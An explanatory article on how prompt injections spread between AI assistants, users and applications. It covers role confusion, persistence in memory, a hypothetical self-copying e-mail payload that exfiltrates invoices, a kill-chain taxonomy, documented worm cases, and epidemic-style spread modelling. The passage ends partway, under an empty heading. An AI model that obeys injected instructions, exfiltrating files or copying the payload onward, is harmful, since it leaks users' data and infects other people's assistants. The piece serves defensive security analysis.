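# How injected instructions spread between users, devices and applications that use language models

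## How text written for one AI assistant comes to instruct another

A prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. A stranger may hide such text in a web page, an e-mail or a file of source code, and the model that reads it may be part of a chatbot, an e-mail assistant or a program that writes software. The term dates from September 2022. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), people at first saw the problem mainly as a way of manipulating a chatbot's answers. Assistants have since gained the ability to send messages, edit files and operate other programs. An assistant that obeys an injected instruction may now copy it into an e-mail or a shared document, where another person's assistant reads it. Brodt and colleagues use the name promptware for prompts engineered to behave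 like malware, including by spreading from victim to victim.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, then adds that token to the text and predicts again. Anything the model needs to take into account must be in that text. When somebody asks an assistant to answer an e-mail, the software around the model therefore assembles a long text from several authors. The developer's system instructions, which define what the assistant is for and what it must refuse, usually come first. The user's request follows, and then the material the software has fetched, such as the e-mail itself and earlier messages in the thread. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a Microsoft paper by Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), describes the result as a single stream in which the model cannot tell which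 section came from which source.

Developers label each stretch of text that current models receive with role tags, which show whether it comes from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. They train the model to put system instructions above the user's, and to use text from a tool as information but never obey instructions in it. However, the tags are part of the same input as the text they label, and no separate mechanism enforces the ranking the model learned in training.

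Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly wording affects the role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on that activity. Then they took messages that real users had written to chatbots and relabelled them as tool output. In four models, the classifier still rated the text as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88%, so the wording had outweighed the tag.

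A further test linked this to behaviour. The researchers asked an agent (a language model connected to tools that let it read, write and act) to summarise web pages. They hid the same command in the pages, to send out a private file, and varied only the framing around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The four models in the classifier study have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the measurements don't show how larger systems represent the same text.

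Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the typed text to the database separately, as data that it never executes. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation because it only ever predicts the next token, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025, writing that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

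Still, newer models resist most injected instructions. OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find injections that work, and then trains its public models against them. OpenAI calls its earlier models highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several benchmarks of injections met while browsing or using developer tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol.

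Ye and colleagues argue that such gains come from memorising known attack patterns, which a new phrasing can evade. They did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, and training against an attacker that keeps inventing phrasings at least partly addresses their objection. Either way, the resistance only makes attacks succeed less often, and someone who can try enough times will sometimes get through.

### Direct and indirect injection

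In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. He types into the chatbot's window to try to override the developer's instructions, and needs only access to that window. In an indirect prompt injection, which Brodt and colleagues date to 2023, the attacker places instructions in content that the assistant will read for the user, who is the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve him.

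Injected instructions spread between users through a series of indirect injections. An attacker may type the first one himself, but from the second victim onward, an earlier victim's assistant has put the text where the next assistant will find it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes early systems in which one person talked to one model. Instructions could hardly spread this way in those systems, but a conversation today may include content from many sources, including the internet.

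When OpenAI published that account in November 2025, it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to any significant extent. On 7 October 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing e-mails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a lure for the human reader. This finding does not establish whether assistants obey those instructions.

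### Tools, connectors, retrieval and memory

How much harm an obeyed instruction does, and whether it can spread further, depends on the software around the model. A tool is a function that this software runs when the model writes a request for it, such as searching the web, sending a message or running a command. A connector links the assistant to an account in another application, such as a mailbox, calendar or cloud drive, often with the user's own permissions. Retrieval lets the assistant draw on a store of documents too large to fit in the model's input. The software searches the store for passages related to the request and adds the best matches to the input. Long-term memory is a set of notes that the assistant keeps between conversations so that users don't have to repeat details such as their job title or meeting preferences.

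With all this equipment, the model reads more text by more authors. OpenAI writes that its browser agent can encounter untrusted instructions in places such as e-mails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. The company adds that a misled agent might forward a sensitive e-mail, send money or delete files in the cloud.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows the terms "source" and "sink" from software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an instruction that spreads, the sink is the ability to write where another assistant reads. A chatbot that can only answer in its own window hardly has one, because its user would have to copy the text to another assistant.

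### One payload, from inbox to inbox

A hypothetical case shows how many things must go right for the attacker. Marta runs the office of a building firm, and her assistant can read her mailbox and send replies. She receives an e-mail that looks like a supplier's question about delivery dates. The e-mail, called the carrier, contains injected text, called the payload. The payload consists of a harmful task (collect recent invoices and send them to an outside address) and an instruction to include the payload in any reply.

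The message carrying the instructions has to get past any filters the firm runs to reach the mailbox. It contains no program and perhaps no link, so a filter that looks for those will find nothing.

The assistant then has to read the message. If Marta opens it and replies herself, the payload does nothing, and she may not even notice the few odd words. It can take effect when she asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, or when a search of the mailbox brings up the message, and the software copies the text into the stream the model reads.

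*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, distinguishes reading an injected instruction from obeying it. An input can contain an injected instruction that the model neither recognises nor follows. The payload takes effect only if the model acts on it instead of, or in addition to, Marta's request. OpenAI advises users against broad requests, such as telling an agent to go through their mail and do whatever is needed, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. In testing, a 2025 e-mail injection that outside researchers reported to OpenAI worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's e-mails, with every relevant source read and checked.

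Once the model follows the injected instructions, Marta's assistant is a host. It may carry out the harmful task at once, but the payload spreads only if the assistant also copies it into an output that leaves Marta's account. That requires either permission to send or a draft that Marta approves without looking closely. The copy must also be good enough to work again. A model that paraphrases the supplier's message, or trims it to a two-line summary, may break the payload without anyone noticing it.

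The reply may reproduce the payload in full and also go to Tomas, the site manager. The payload then spreads only if Tomas uses an assistant on the message and its model, perhaps from a different company, follows instructions that the attacker may have tuned for Marta's model. This transfer from one host to a new one is called a hop, and the payload can make another if Tomas's assistant can also write to somebody. Tomas is easier to deceive than Marta was, because her e-mail came from a stranger and his comes from her real account. Brodt and colleagues point out that recipients cannot distinguish such messages from legitimate ones.

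In an OpenAI simulation, an assistant copied an injected instruction from an e-mail into its own reply. According to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, a user asked the assistant to answer the e-mail and arrange a training session. The e-mail contained a rule that the reply must quote the original in full, and the assistant complied, so its reply also contained the injection. Many mail programs quote the original by default, so the copying may not have looked like misbehaviour to someone reading the reply. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the disclosure to 25 September 2026 and notes that OpenAI observed no impact outside simulated tool calls. Any assistant that later read the thread would have received the instruction, but the experiment, as Antipov describes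 it, does not show that it would have obeyed.

### Two ways for a payload to come back

A payload that exists only in a conversation's stream is lost when the conversation ends. Persistence means that a payload survives beyond the session in which it arrived, and Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of it.

Under retrieval-dependent persistence, the payload stays in an e-mail, a calendar entry or a document and returns only when a search fetches it. For example, the supplier's message remains in Marta's mailbox after she has answered it. Three weeks later she asks about delivery dates, the search fetches that message, and the payload enters the model's input again. If she had asked about the holiday rota, the search would probably not have fetched it. The payload's return is therefore a matter of chance, but an attacker can improve the odds by choosing a subject that people often ask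 about.

In retrieval-independent persistence, the payload is stored in the assistant's long-term memory, called "memories" in ChatGPT and "saved information" in Gemini. The software then loads it into every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. The model is certain to receive the text again but may still not follow it, so Brodt and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that this form guarantees reactivation. However, a high success rate matters less to an attacker who gets another attempt in every conversation.

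The delay also makes the cause hard to trace. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the firm Conscia, warns that an assistant may act on a planted instruction weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. He adds that, so far, mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique.

Memory is a more dependable place to hide a payload, but not obviously a better one for spreading it. A user's memory normally serves only that user's assistant, so that assistant must still write the payload somewhere else before another user's assistant can read it. A document in a shared folder can reach every assistant that searches the folder without any assistant having to copy it.

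### One success, many victims

Brodt and colleagues describe spread as a shift from 1:1 to 1:n, in which a single successful injection can compromise several systems instead of one. A poisoned web page can also affect many users, but only those whose applications retrieve it. An injection that copies itself removes that limit, because each new host can place copies where the attacker could not write, such as an internal mail thread. If the injection first arrived by e-mail, deleting that e-mail leaves all the copies in place.

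In documented cases, injected instructions have begun to persist and to spread to other systems. Brodt and colleagues examined thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The instructions did not persist or move to another system in any of the 2023 cases. Of the twelve cases from 2024, five involved persistence and three involved movement to another system, including Morris II, an experimental worm that copied itself through e-mail assistants. These are prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. But they show that payloads can travel by quite different routes, which Brodt and colleagues propose to describe by the boundary crossed, the channel used and the mechanism.

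## Classifying spread by boundary, channel and mechanism

Suppose Marta's assistant quotes the supplier's message in full in her reply, and Tomas's assistant reads the reply and also obeys the injected instructions. Brodt and colleagues propose recording three things separately for every attack: the boundary it crosses (here, from one user to another), the channel it uses (e-mail) and the mechanism that moves it (Marta's assistant copying the instructions).

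A boundary separates one victim from the next. It may lie between two agents working on the same task, two applications, two users or two devices.

The channel is the route an injected instruction takes between users, devices or applications. Shared content means documents, calendars, posts or files that several users' assistants read. A communication channel carries messages addressed to a person or another agent. In a data pipeline, one system stores or processes text and another takes the result as input. For example, a complaint that a customer types into a web form may appear in an engineer's task list.

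The mechanism is what makes the payload spread. In self-replication, the payload makes its host write another copy of it. In permission abuse, the payload uses access the host already has. For example, an assistant that can read a calendar and start video calls may start a call on the payload's instructions. In pipeline traversal, ordinary processing delivers the text, so no assistant has to misbehave.

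Brodt and colleagues call these dimensions orthogonal, meaning that an attack's position on one should not determine its position on another. They allow a single attack to cross several boundaries or combine several mechanisms, and they leave the lists open to additions.

They also divide spread into on-device and off-device. On-device spread reaches other applications on the machine where the payload first took effect, for example when a calendar invitation makes a phone's assistant open Zoom. Off-device spread reaches other people's systems, as an e-mail worm does. The division helps defenders because narrowing an assistant's permissions limits on-device spread, while checking its output for text copied from its input limits off-device spread. But the division suits phones better than cloud services. If a complaint passes from a customer-service website to an engineering team's website,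 and an assistant on a third server reads it there, it is hard to say which device the payload started on.

### Where spread comes in an attack

A kill chain lists the steps of an attack, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. In 2011, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published the best-known one for computer intrusions, and Brodt and colleagues later adapted it to language models. Their first version, from January 2026, had five stages, and a revision has seven.

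The attack begins with initial access, when the payload enters the model's input. If the payload contains a request that the model was trained to refuse, the next stage is privilege escalation, which overcomes that refusal. In reconnaissance, the payload gets the model to reveal what files, tools and services it can reach. Conventional intruders mostly do this before they break in, but here the victim's own model does it afterwards. The next two stages are persistence and command and control, in which the host repeatedly fetches new instructions from a place the attacker can edit. Lateral movement, the sixth stage, covers every kind of spread described above. The last stage, actions on objective, is the theft, fraud or damage that the attacker wanted.

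Attacks often don't follow the stages in numbered order. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge stages. In their survey, three of the eight attacks from 2025 and 2026 that moved laterally had no persistence. No attack completed more than five stages, and only two had command and control that worked through prompts alone.

Researchers also disagree about where one stage ends and another begins. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides privilege escalation into two kinds. Alignment bypass gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Capability abuse steers an agent into using permissions it already holds, which may need no persuasion beyond the injection itself. McHugh classifies the calendar invitation that reached smart-home devices and Zoom as privilege escalation through inherited permissions, while Brodt and colleagues classify it as lateral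 movement. Both descriptions are accurate, and McHugh allows a component to match several of the seven stages and a stage to match several components, so the disagreement matters little when analysing a single attack, but more when counting how many attacks reached a given stage.

### Eleven cases of lateral movement

Brodt and colleagues surveyed 36 cases and found lateral movement in none of the three from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024, and eight of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026.

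They do not place these eleven cases on all three of their dimensions. Each gets one label, and the labels mix the dimensions. Seven name a mechanism (permission abuse four times, self-replication twice and pipeline traversal once). Two name a boundary, "cross-agent" and "cross-application". The remaining two, "supply chain" and "Git propagation", name routes that correspond only roughly to a channel. (Git is the system most programmers use to store and share successive versions of their code.)

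The table below fills in the missing dimensions. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from what the attack did. Entries without one restate Brodt and colleagues' labels. "None" in the channel column means the payload's text did not spread beyond the first host.

| Case | Host and carrier | Boundary | Channel | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (2024) | E-mail assistant; e-mail | User* | Communication channel* | Self-replication |
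| Prompt Infection (2024) | Cooperating agents; message between agents | Agent | Communication channel* | Self-replication* |
| Third case from 2024 | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed | Permission abuse |
| Invitation Is All You Need (2025) | Google Assistant; calendar invitation | Application and device* | None* | Permission abuse |
| Devin port exposure (2025) | Devin, a coding agent; untrusted content | Unclear* | None* | Permission abuse |
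| Copilot backdoor (2025) | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant; problem report on a code-sharing site | User* | Data pipeline* | Pipeline traversal* |
| AgentFlayer (2025) | Cursor, a code editor; support ticket | Application* | Data pipeline* | Pipeline traversal |
| IdentityMesh (2025) | Comet, an AI browser; problem report on a code-sharing site | Application | None* | Permission abuse* |
| AgentHopper (2025) | Coding assistants; code repository | User* | Shared content* | Self-replication* |
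| Agentic ProbLLMs (2025) | Claude operating a computer; web page | Application* | None* | Permission abuse |
| ZombieAgent (2026) | ChatGPT; e-mail or file | User* | Communication channel* | Self-replication |

The third case from 2024 stays unplaced because the label "permission abuse" fixes neither a boundary nor a channel.

Some of the inferred placements could reasonably be different. For example, a code repository is shared content because many developers' assistants read its files, but it is also part of the pipeline that turns written code into finished software.

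### How independent the dimensions are

Four boundaries, three channels and three mechanisms make 36 possible combinations. Six of the eleven cases can be classified on all three dimensions. They fall into five combinations, because Morris II and ZombieAgent both copy themselves from user to user by message. Eleven cases could not have filled all 36 combinations, so the empty ones prove little by themselves.

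The definitions are a better test. Pipeline traversal needs a data pipeline, so naming the mechanism also names the channel. Permission abuse has the opposite problem, because it hardly uses a channel. When a calendar invitation makes an assistant open Zoom, Zoom receives a command but not the payload. No second model reads the injected text, so there is no hop and no new host. Listing the calendar as the channel would record how the attacker got in, not how the attack went further. Permission abuse is also unlikely to cross from one user to another, because the access it exploits is normally limited to the user's own account.

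Of the three mechanisms, only self-replication combines freely with boundary and channel, so the claim that the dimensions are independent holds only for that mechanism. The table lists self-replication between agents by message, and between users by both message and shared files. It lists no case between agents through shared files, but the definitions allow one, and it could occur among agents that work from a common folder.

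The mechanisms also overlap. A payload can copy itself only by using its host's permission to write, so every self-replicating attack also abuses a permission. Brodt and colleagues classified ZombieAgent as permission abuse in their first version and as self-replication in the revision. They also moved IdentityMesh from pipeline traversal to "cross-application", which isn't a mechanism.

AgentFlayer has kept its label, but the first version gives two accounts of its lateral movement. In one, the payload moves when a support ticket passes automatically from the customer-service system to the engineers' system. In the other, the movement comes later, when the code editor uses its permissions to search files far beyond the ticket. Both steps happened, so an analyst who classified each step instead of the whole attack would not have to choose between the two accounts.

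None of the three mechanisms describes "thread poisoning" well. The term comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. According to the ATLAS entry, as republished on the website PromptRiskDB, an agent may serve several people in one Slack channel, and a single malicious message from one of them can influence how it later behaves towards the others. Everyone is exposed to the same message without the agent copying it or a pipeline delivering it, and the agent need not reach into another application. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the general point that an attack can reach a whole population through common distribution or broadcast, without passing from peer to peer. The list of mechanisms is open, so common exposure could be added to it, and this may be the most important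 mechanism for a shared document that a hundred assistants consult.

### The limits of the survey

Lateral movement rose from 25% of the cases in 2024 to 38% in 2025 and 2026, but most of the increase depends on two of the eight recent cases, which barely qualify. In the Devin case, an injection makes a coding agent open a port on its own machine to the internet. This lets outsiders in, but the payload does not take over another agent or application. In the Copilot case, an injection makes a coding assistant insert a backdoor, a hidden way into a program. The backdoor may reach everyone who installs the software, but it is ordinary code and works whether or not they use an AI assistant. If these two are not counted as lateral movement, the recent figure is six of 21 cases, or 29%.

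The choice of prominent cases is a larger difficulty, and the survey counts a demonstration the same as an incident. The ten cases named in the table all come from academics, security firms or independent security researchers. Nassi, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the studies behind two of them, Morris II and the calendar invitation. So the rise may reflect what researchers chose to try as assistants gained more connections, and it is not evidence that criminals have made injections spread.

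Matsuoka avoids this confusion by grading evidence. Level A is for a mechanism that somebody built and measured under controlled conditions, level B for dangerous behaviour observed in an unmodified product or public package, level C for a confirmed attack in the wild, and level D for a hypothesis alone. He grades each step of an attack separately and treats a path made up of level A steps as a constructed scenario until someone observes the whole path. By that standard, the ten named cases would get an A or B.

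The totals are inconsistent too. The number of cases that reached four or more stages is 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in the summary table. The 15 equals the figure for 2025 and 2026 alone, so the introduction may leave out the earlier years. For 2024, the number of cases with persistence is five in one place and six in another, and the number with five stages is two or three. These discrepancies do not affect the eleven cases of lateral movement, but they show how much such counts depend on decisions about single cases. In a survey of this size, one decision can shift a percentage by several points.

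### Two other classifications

MITRE's catalogue entry *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* defines the technique as an injection designed to make a model reproduce the prompt in its output, which allows the prompt to propagate to other models and persist on the system. This definition closely matches the self-replication of Brodt and colleagues, but MITRE classifies it differently. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* lists the entry under Persistence, MITRE's heading for attempts to maintain a foothold, with Morris II as the only case study. Morris II is the best-known example of spread between users, but PromptRiskDB's *Morris II Worm* lists its seven steps under Execution, AI Model Access and Persistence, none of which is a heading for spread.

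This makes some sense, because a copy in a second mailbox helps the payload survive. But a payload can persist for months in one assistant's memory without reaching anyone else, and persistence and spread call for different defences. The catalogue also splits cross-user spread between two entries, because it lists thread poisoning as a separate technique. An analyst studying how injections get from one person to another has to check both entries, and neither classifies cases by boundary or channel.

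The catalogue separates experiments from real attacks more clearly than the survey does. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of maturity. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The catalogue grades prompt self-replication as "demonstrated".

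McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, also use three dimensions that they call orthogonal, but only one, propagation behaviour, concerns spread. The others are the delivery vector (direct or indirect) and the modality, which covers images, sound, code and combinations with older attacks on websites. They divide propagation behaviour into two classes. In recursive injection, an injected prompt makes the system generate further prompts that compromise it more deeply, and the changes may outlast the conversation. In autonomous propagation, the prompt spreads to other systems, either between agents ("multi-agent infection") or through e-mail assistants and chains of documents ("AI worms").

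Recursive injection is closer to persistence than to spread, because the same system remains the victim throughout. The two forms of autonomous propagation both work by self-replication and differ in the boundary they cross. Permission abuse and pipeline traversal have no class of their own under propagation. An attack in which one plug-in makes an assistant operate another is classed under modality, as injection combined with an older web attack. This classification therefore works well for worms but poorly for everything else in the table. Brodt and colleagues' scheme has overlapping classes, but it at least has a place for those other cases, such as an attack through a support ticket.

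### Whether to call it malware

Brodt and colleagues define promptware as any input, in text or another medium, that somebody gives to an application built on a language model in order to trigger malicious activity by exploiting the application's permissions. They argue that it should be treated as malware because many attacks now go through several steps, as conventional malware does, while the phrase "prompt injection" suggests a single flaw. In an essay of February 2026, they compare these attacks to Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and to NotPetya, which spread through company networks in 2017. They conclude that defenders should assume the injection will succeed and should break the attack at a later step. Treating the attacks as malware also gives security staff familiar words for the results, such as "spyware" when an assistant secretly streams video and "infostealer"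 when it sends out private files.

However, the definition is much broader than the argument, because it does not require persistence, copying or even a second step. The paper's examples include a customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar, which does not resemble an infection.

They have since softened the claim. The first version of the paper called these attacks "a distinct class of malware", while the February essay uses the phrase "a distinct class of malware execution mechanisms". McHugh cites the paper under a later title that calls the result a "Multistep Malware Delivery Mechanism". The new wording better fits several of the surveyed attacks, in which the injection only gets a coding agent to run a command. A conventional remote-control program then takes over, and the language model is no longer involved.

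The malware analogy is weaker when no conventional attack follows the injection. A machine executes a computer virus's code exactly, whereas McHugh points out that payloads for language models do not run deterministically, and he recommends recording a range of success rates instead of a plain yes or no. Many different wordings can also produce the same harmful action, so McHugh argues that matching strings fails and that analysts should classify attacks by their intended effect. Because antivirus software has long relied on recognising known samples, a defender who takes the word "malware" literally may expect a list of known prompts to work as well. McHugh uses malware terms himself, calling the payload "the shellcode" and using "carrier" in its malware sense. He objects only to treating an analogy that helps describe an attack as a guide to preventing it.

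The security firm Kodem is blunter. Its *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* welcomes the kill chain as a correction but argues that it relies too heavily on the comparison with malware and gives too little attention to the architectural controls that prevent harm. The second criticism is fair of the paper's first version, which mentions defences only in general terms, but the revision assesses about twenty kinds. The paper's main advice, to expect injections and limit what they can do, can be accepted without calling anything malware, because it follows equally well from David C's description of the model as a confusable deputy.

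The choice of word has practical consequences for an investigator. Matsuoka separates executable malware hidden in a model's files from a clean model that an injected prompt has temporarily hijacked, and both from instructions stored in a memory or configuration file. All three can leave the same record of tool calls, but each needs different evidence and a different remedy. A hijacked model contains no foreign program, and replacing the model would change nothing. The investigator has to find the injected text and, if it has copied itself, every mailbox and folder that now holds it. When the text has copied itself, the work resembles cleaning up after a worm, and calling it malware helps people understand what they are facing.

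## Calculating whether a self-copying instruction spreads

The size of such a clean-up depends mostly on how many new hosts each host produces. Epidemiologists call the average number of people one patient infects the reproduction number, or R, and the same measure applies to a payload that copies itself. Suppose a hundred assistants carry a payload. If R is 0.5, they infect fifty more, which infect another twenty-five, and the outbreak dies out. If R is 2, they infect two hundred, which infect another four hundred, and the payload keeps spreading until few uninfected assistants remain.

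### Four factors

*R* is the product of four quantities. The first, *n*, is the number of places where a host writes the payload for other assistants to find. An e-mail to thirty people counts as thirty places, and so does one file that thirty people use. The second, *e*, is the chance that an assistant reads the text at any one of those places. The third, *a*, is the chance that the assistant then obeys a working payload. The fourth, *c*, is the chance that the copy works, meaning that the host wrote it out and lost nothing essential.

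A place yields a new host only if the copy works, an assistant reads it and that assistant obeys. On average, then, each place yields e × a × c new hosts, and n places yield

R = n × e × a × c

Broken copies lower only c, so anyone estimating a must test with working copies. The formula covers only self-replication, not permission abuse, which produces no new hosts, or pipeline traversal, where the number of readers depends on the pipeline rather than on what a host writes.

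### Two invented examples

Both examples use invented numbers. Suppose Marta's assistant sends the payload to 30 people before anyone notices. One recipient in five has an assistant that reads the message, one assistant in ten obeys, and nine copies in ten work:

30 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

This outbreak dies out. A hundred hosts lead to 54 others, which lead to 29, which lead to 16. The attacker still gains from the copying, because each host he creates himself leads to about 1.2 more on average over all generations, which more than doubles his reach.

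Now suppose the assistant writes the payload into a template for site reports that 40 colleagues use. Their assistants open the template more often than they would read any one e-mail, so e rises to 0.5, while a and c stay the same:

40 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8

If every new host infects another template that has forty other users, the fifth generation contains about 19 hosts. Growth slows earlier inside a single firm, because more copies reach assistants that are already hosts. Once 44% of the assistants within reach are hosts, each new host produces only one more on average.

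Halving obedience from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces R to 0.9. The outbreak then dies out after reaching an average of ten hosts, including the first. Halving the number of colleagues who use the template would have the same effect, since the factors multiply.

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak either. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models how unsafe behaviour passes between agents, whether or not an attacker started it. It calculates R as the number of times an affected agent hands on work before recovering, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the behaviour. In this model, a large cascade has only a non-zero probability when R is above 1. In the template example, the payload has a 26% chance of dying out if each of the forty readings succeeds or fails independently. But all forty colleagues use the same file, so a broken copy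 fails for all of them. Accounting for this raises the chance of dying out to 33%, although R is still 1.8.

### How copying errors accumulate

Even with a c of 0.9, losses build up along a chain of hosts. If nine copies in ten work, 81% of chains survive two hops, 59% survive five and 35% survive ten. These figures assume that every working copy reaches an assistant that reads and obeys it. They also describe single chains, whereas an outbreak with many branches can lose 41% of its chains over five hops and still grow, since R already includes c.

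The calculation treats every copy as either perfect or useless, but a model that rewrites a payload may leave a weaker version, which the next host then copies. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying payload for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. When hosts had to write the payload out themselves, its tone drifted from a coordinator's order towards a colleague's suggestion, and 74% of hops succeeded. At that rate, 22% of chains would survive five hops. When hosts only passed on a link to a web page that contained the payload, 86% of hops succeeded, and when they only recommended an add-on that contained it, 96% did. These rates depend on both how well hosts copied the payload and whether they obeyed it, but most of the difference probably comes from copying, because a model has little to get wrong when it copies a link.

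Hosts may also leave out the payload. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated people exchanged work and personal files, which their assistants read and wrote. In one set of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hosts omitted the payload from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. When they included it, they usually reproduced its copying instruction word for word. The third-hop figures are based on only five surviving copies, but they suggest that c is closer to 0.35 than 0.9. With c at 0.35, R in the template example falls from 1.8 to 0.7.

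In that paper's main experiments, hosts sent each new file through the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the payload. Using such a server keeps c high, but the defender can block the connection to it.

### A projection for 40,000 assistants

Zhang and colleagues tested their payload on a few OpenClaw assistants and then calculated how it might spread across the roughly 40,000 in active use. They used an SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model, in which a cleaned-up assistant is as easy to take over as before. In each "interaction cycle", every assistant contacts five others. A contact succeeds as often as the attack did in the laboratory with the same language model. The five contacts correspond to n × e and the success rate to a × c.

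Operators clean up 5% of hosts per cycle in one version of the projection and 50% in the other. The number of hosts settles where takeovers and clean-ups balance. With k contacts per cycle, success rate s and clean-up rate g, the formula for the long-run share of assistants that are hosts comes to

share = 1 + ln(1 − g) / ln(1 + k × s)

The logarithm of 1 − g is negative, so more cleaning lowers the share.

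| Language model | Success rate (s) | New hosts per host per cycle (k × s) | Long-run share, 5% clean-up | Long-run share, 50% clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 97% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 3.9 | 97% | 56% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 2.8 | 96% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 95% | 37% |

For Minimax-M2.5, the paper gives two estimates of the time to near-saturation, about five cycles and seven to eight. The longer one is more plausible because an outbreak that starts from one host and grows at most 5.2-fold per cycle can reach only about 3,800 hosts in five cycles.

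Zhang and colleagues label k × s as R₀, the usual symbol for R at the start of an outbreak. But k × s is the number of new hosts each host produces per cycle, whereas R counts those it produces over the whole time it is infected. At 5% clean-up, a host stays infected for twenty cycles on average, so R in their model is 21 to 32. In their version with a single contact per cycle and the average success rate of 0.63, each host produces fewer than one new host per cycle, yet the payload persists at 5% clean-up because hosts stay infected long enough to produce more than one each.

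Under the paper's own formula, frequent cleaning alone can prevent compromise on this scale if operators clean up more than two thirds of Kimi-K2.5 hosts per cycle, or more than 81% of Minimax-M2.5 hosts, although the paper concludes that it cannot. Cleaning that many hosts would be quite feasible if a cycle lasted a month, but hopeless if it lasted minutes.

The success rates could be too high or too low. They include up to three attempts on each victim. Counting only the first attempt, Kimi-K2.5's rate falls from 0.40 to 0.22 and its new hosts per cycle from 2.0 to 1.1. The rates could be too low because an attack counted as a success only if the harmful task also ran, and a host can pass the payload on without running that task. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice a strange request to change an assistant's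 settings.

### A simulated town

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated an outbreak among GPT-4o agents instead of calculating it from a formula. They placed 10 to 50 agents in a simulated town. Each turn, the agents paired up at random and held a conversation of four exchanges. One agent started with the payload in place of its system instructions.

Each agent kept memories, and the software retrieved the three with the highest scores for importance, relevance and recency before the agent spoke. GPT-4o rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10. The payload contained text that got the model to rate it 10.

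In the smallest town, all ten agents were hosts after an average of 4.7 turns. It took 6.3 turns for all the agents to become hosts in a town of twenty, and about 10.7 in a town of fifty. The number of hosts rose almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as more and more pairs consisted of two hosts. Lee and Tiwari conclude that the payload spreads more efficiently in larger populations, since a town five times the size took little more than twice as long. But the same would be true of any payload that multiplies at a steady rate. The number of hosts in these towns could at most double each turn, and at that rate it would reach ten in 3.3 turns and fifty in 5.6.

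When the text that raised the rating was removed, GPT-4o gave the payload an average importance of 1.94, other memories displaced it, and it disappeared from the town after about three turns. An agent that no longer retrieves the payload cannot pass it on, so n falls to zero. The same payload thus spread to everyone or to almost no one depending on how the software ranked memories, which a test of a single injection would miss.

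The town was also unusually favourable to the attacker because every agent ran the same model, had no work to do for a user and met a new partner each turn.

### Where averages mislead

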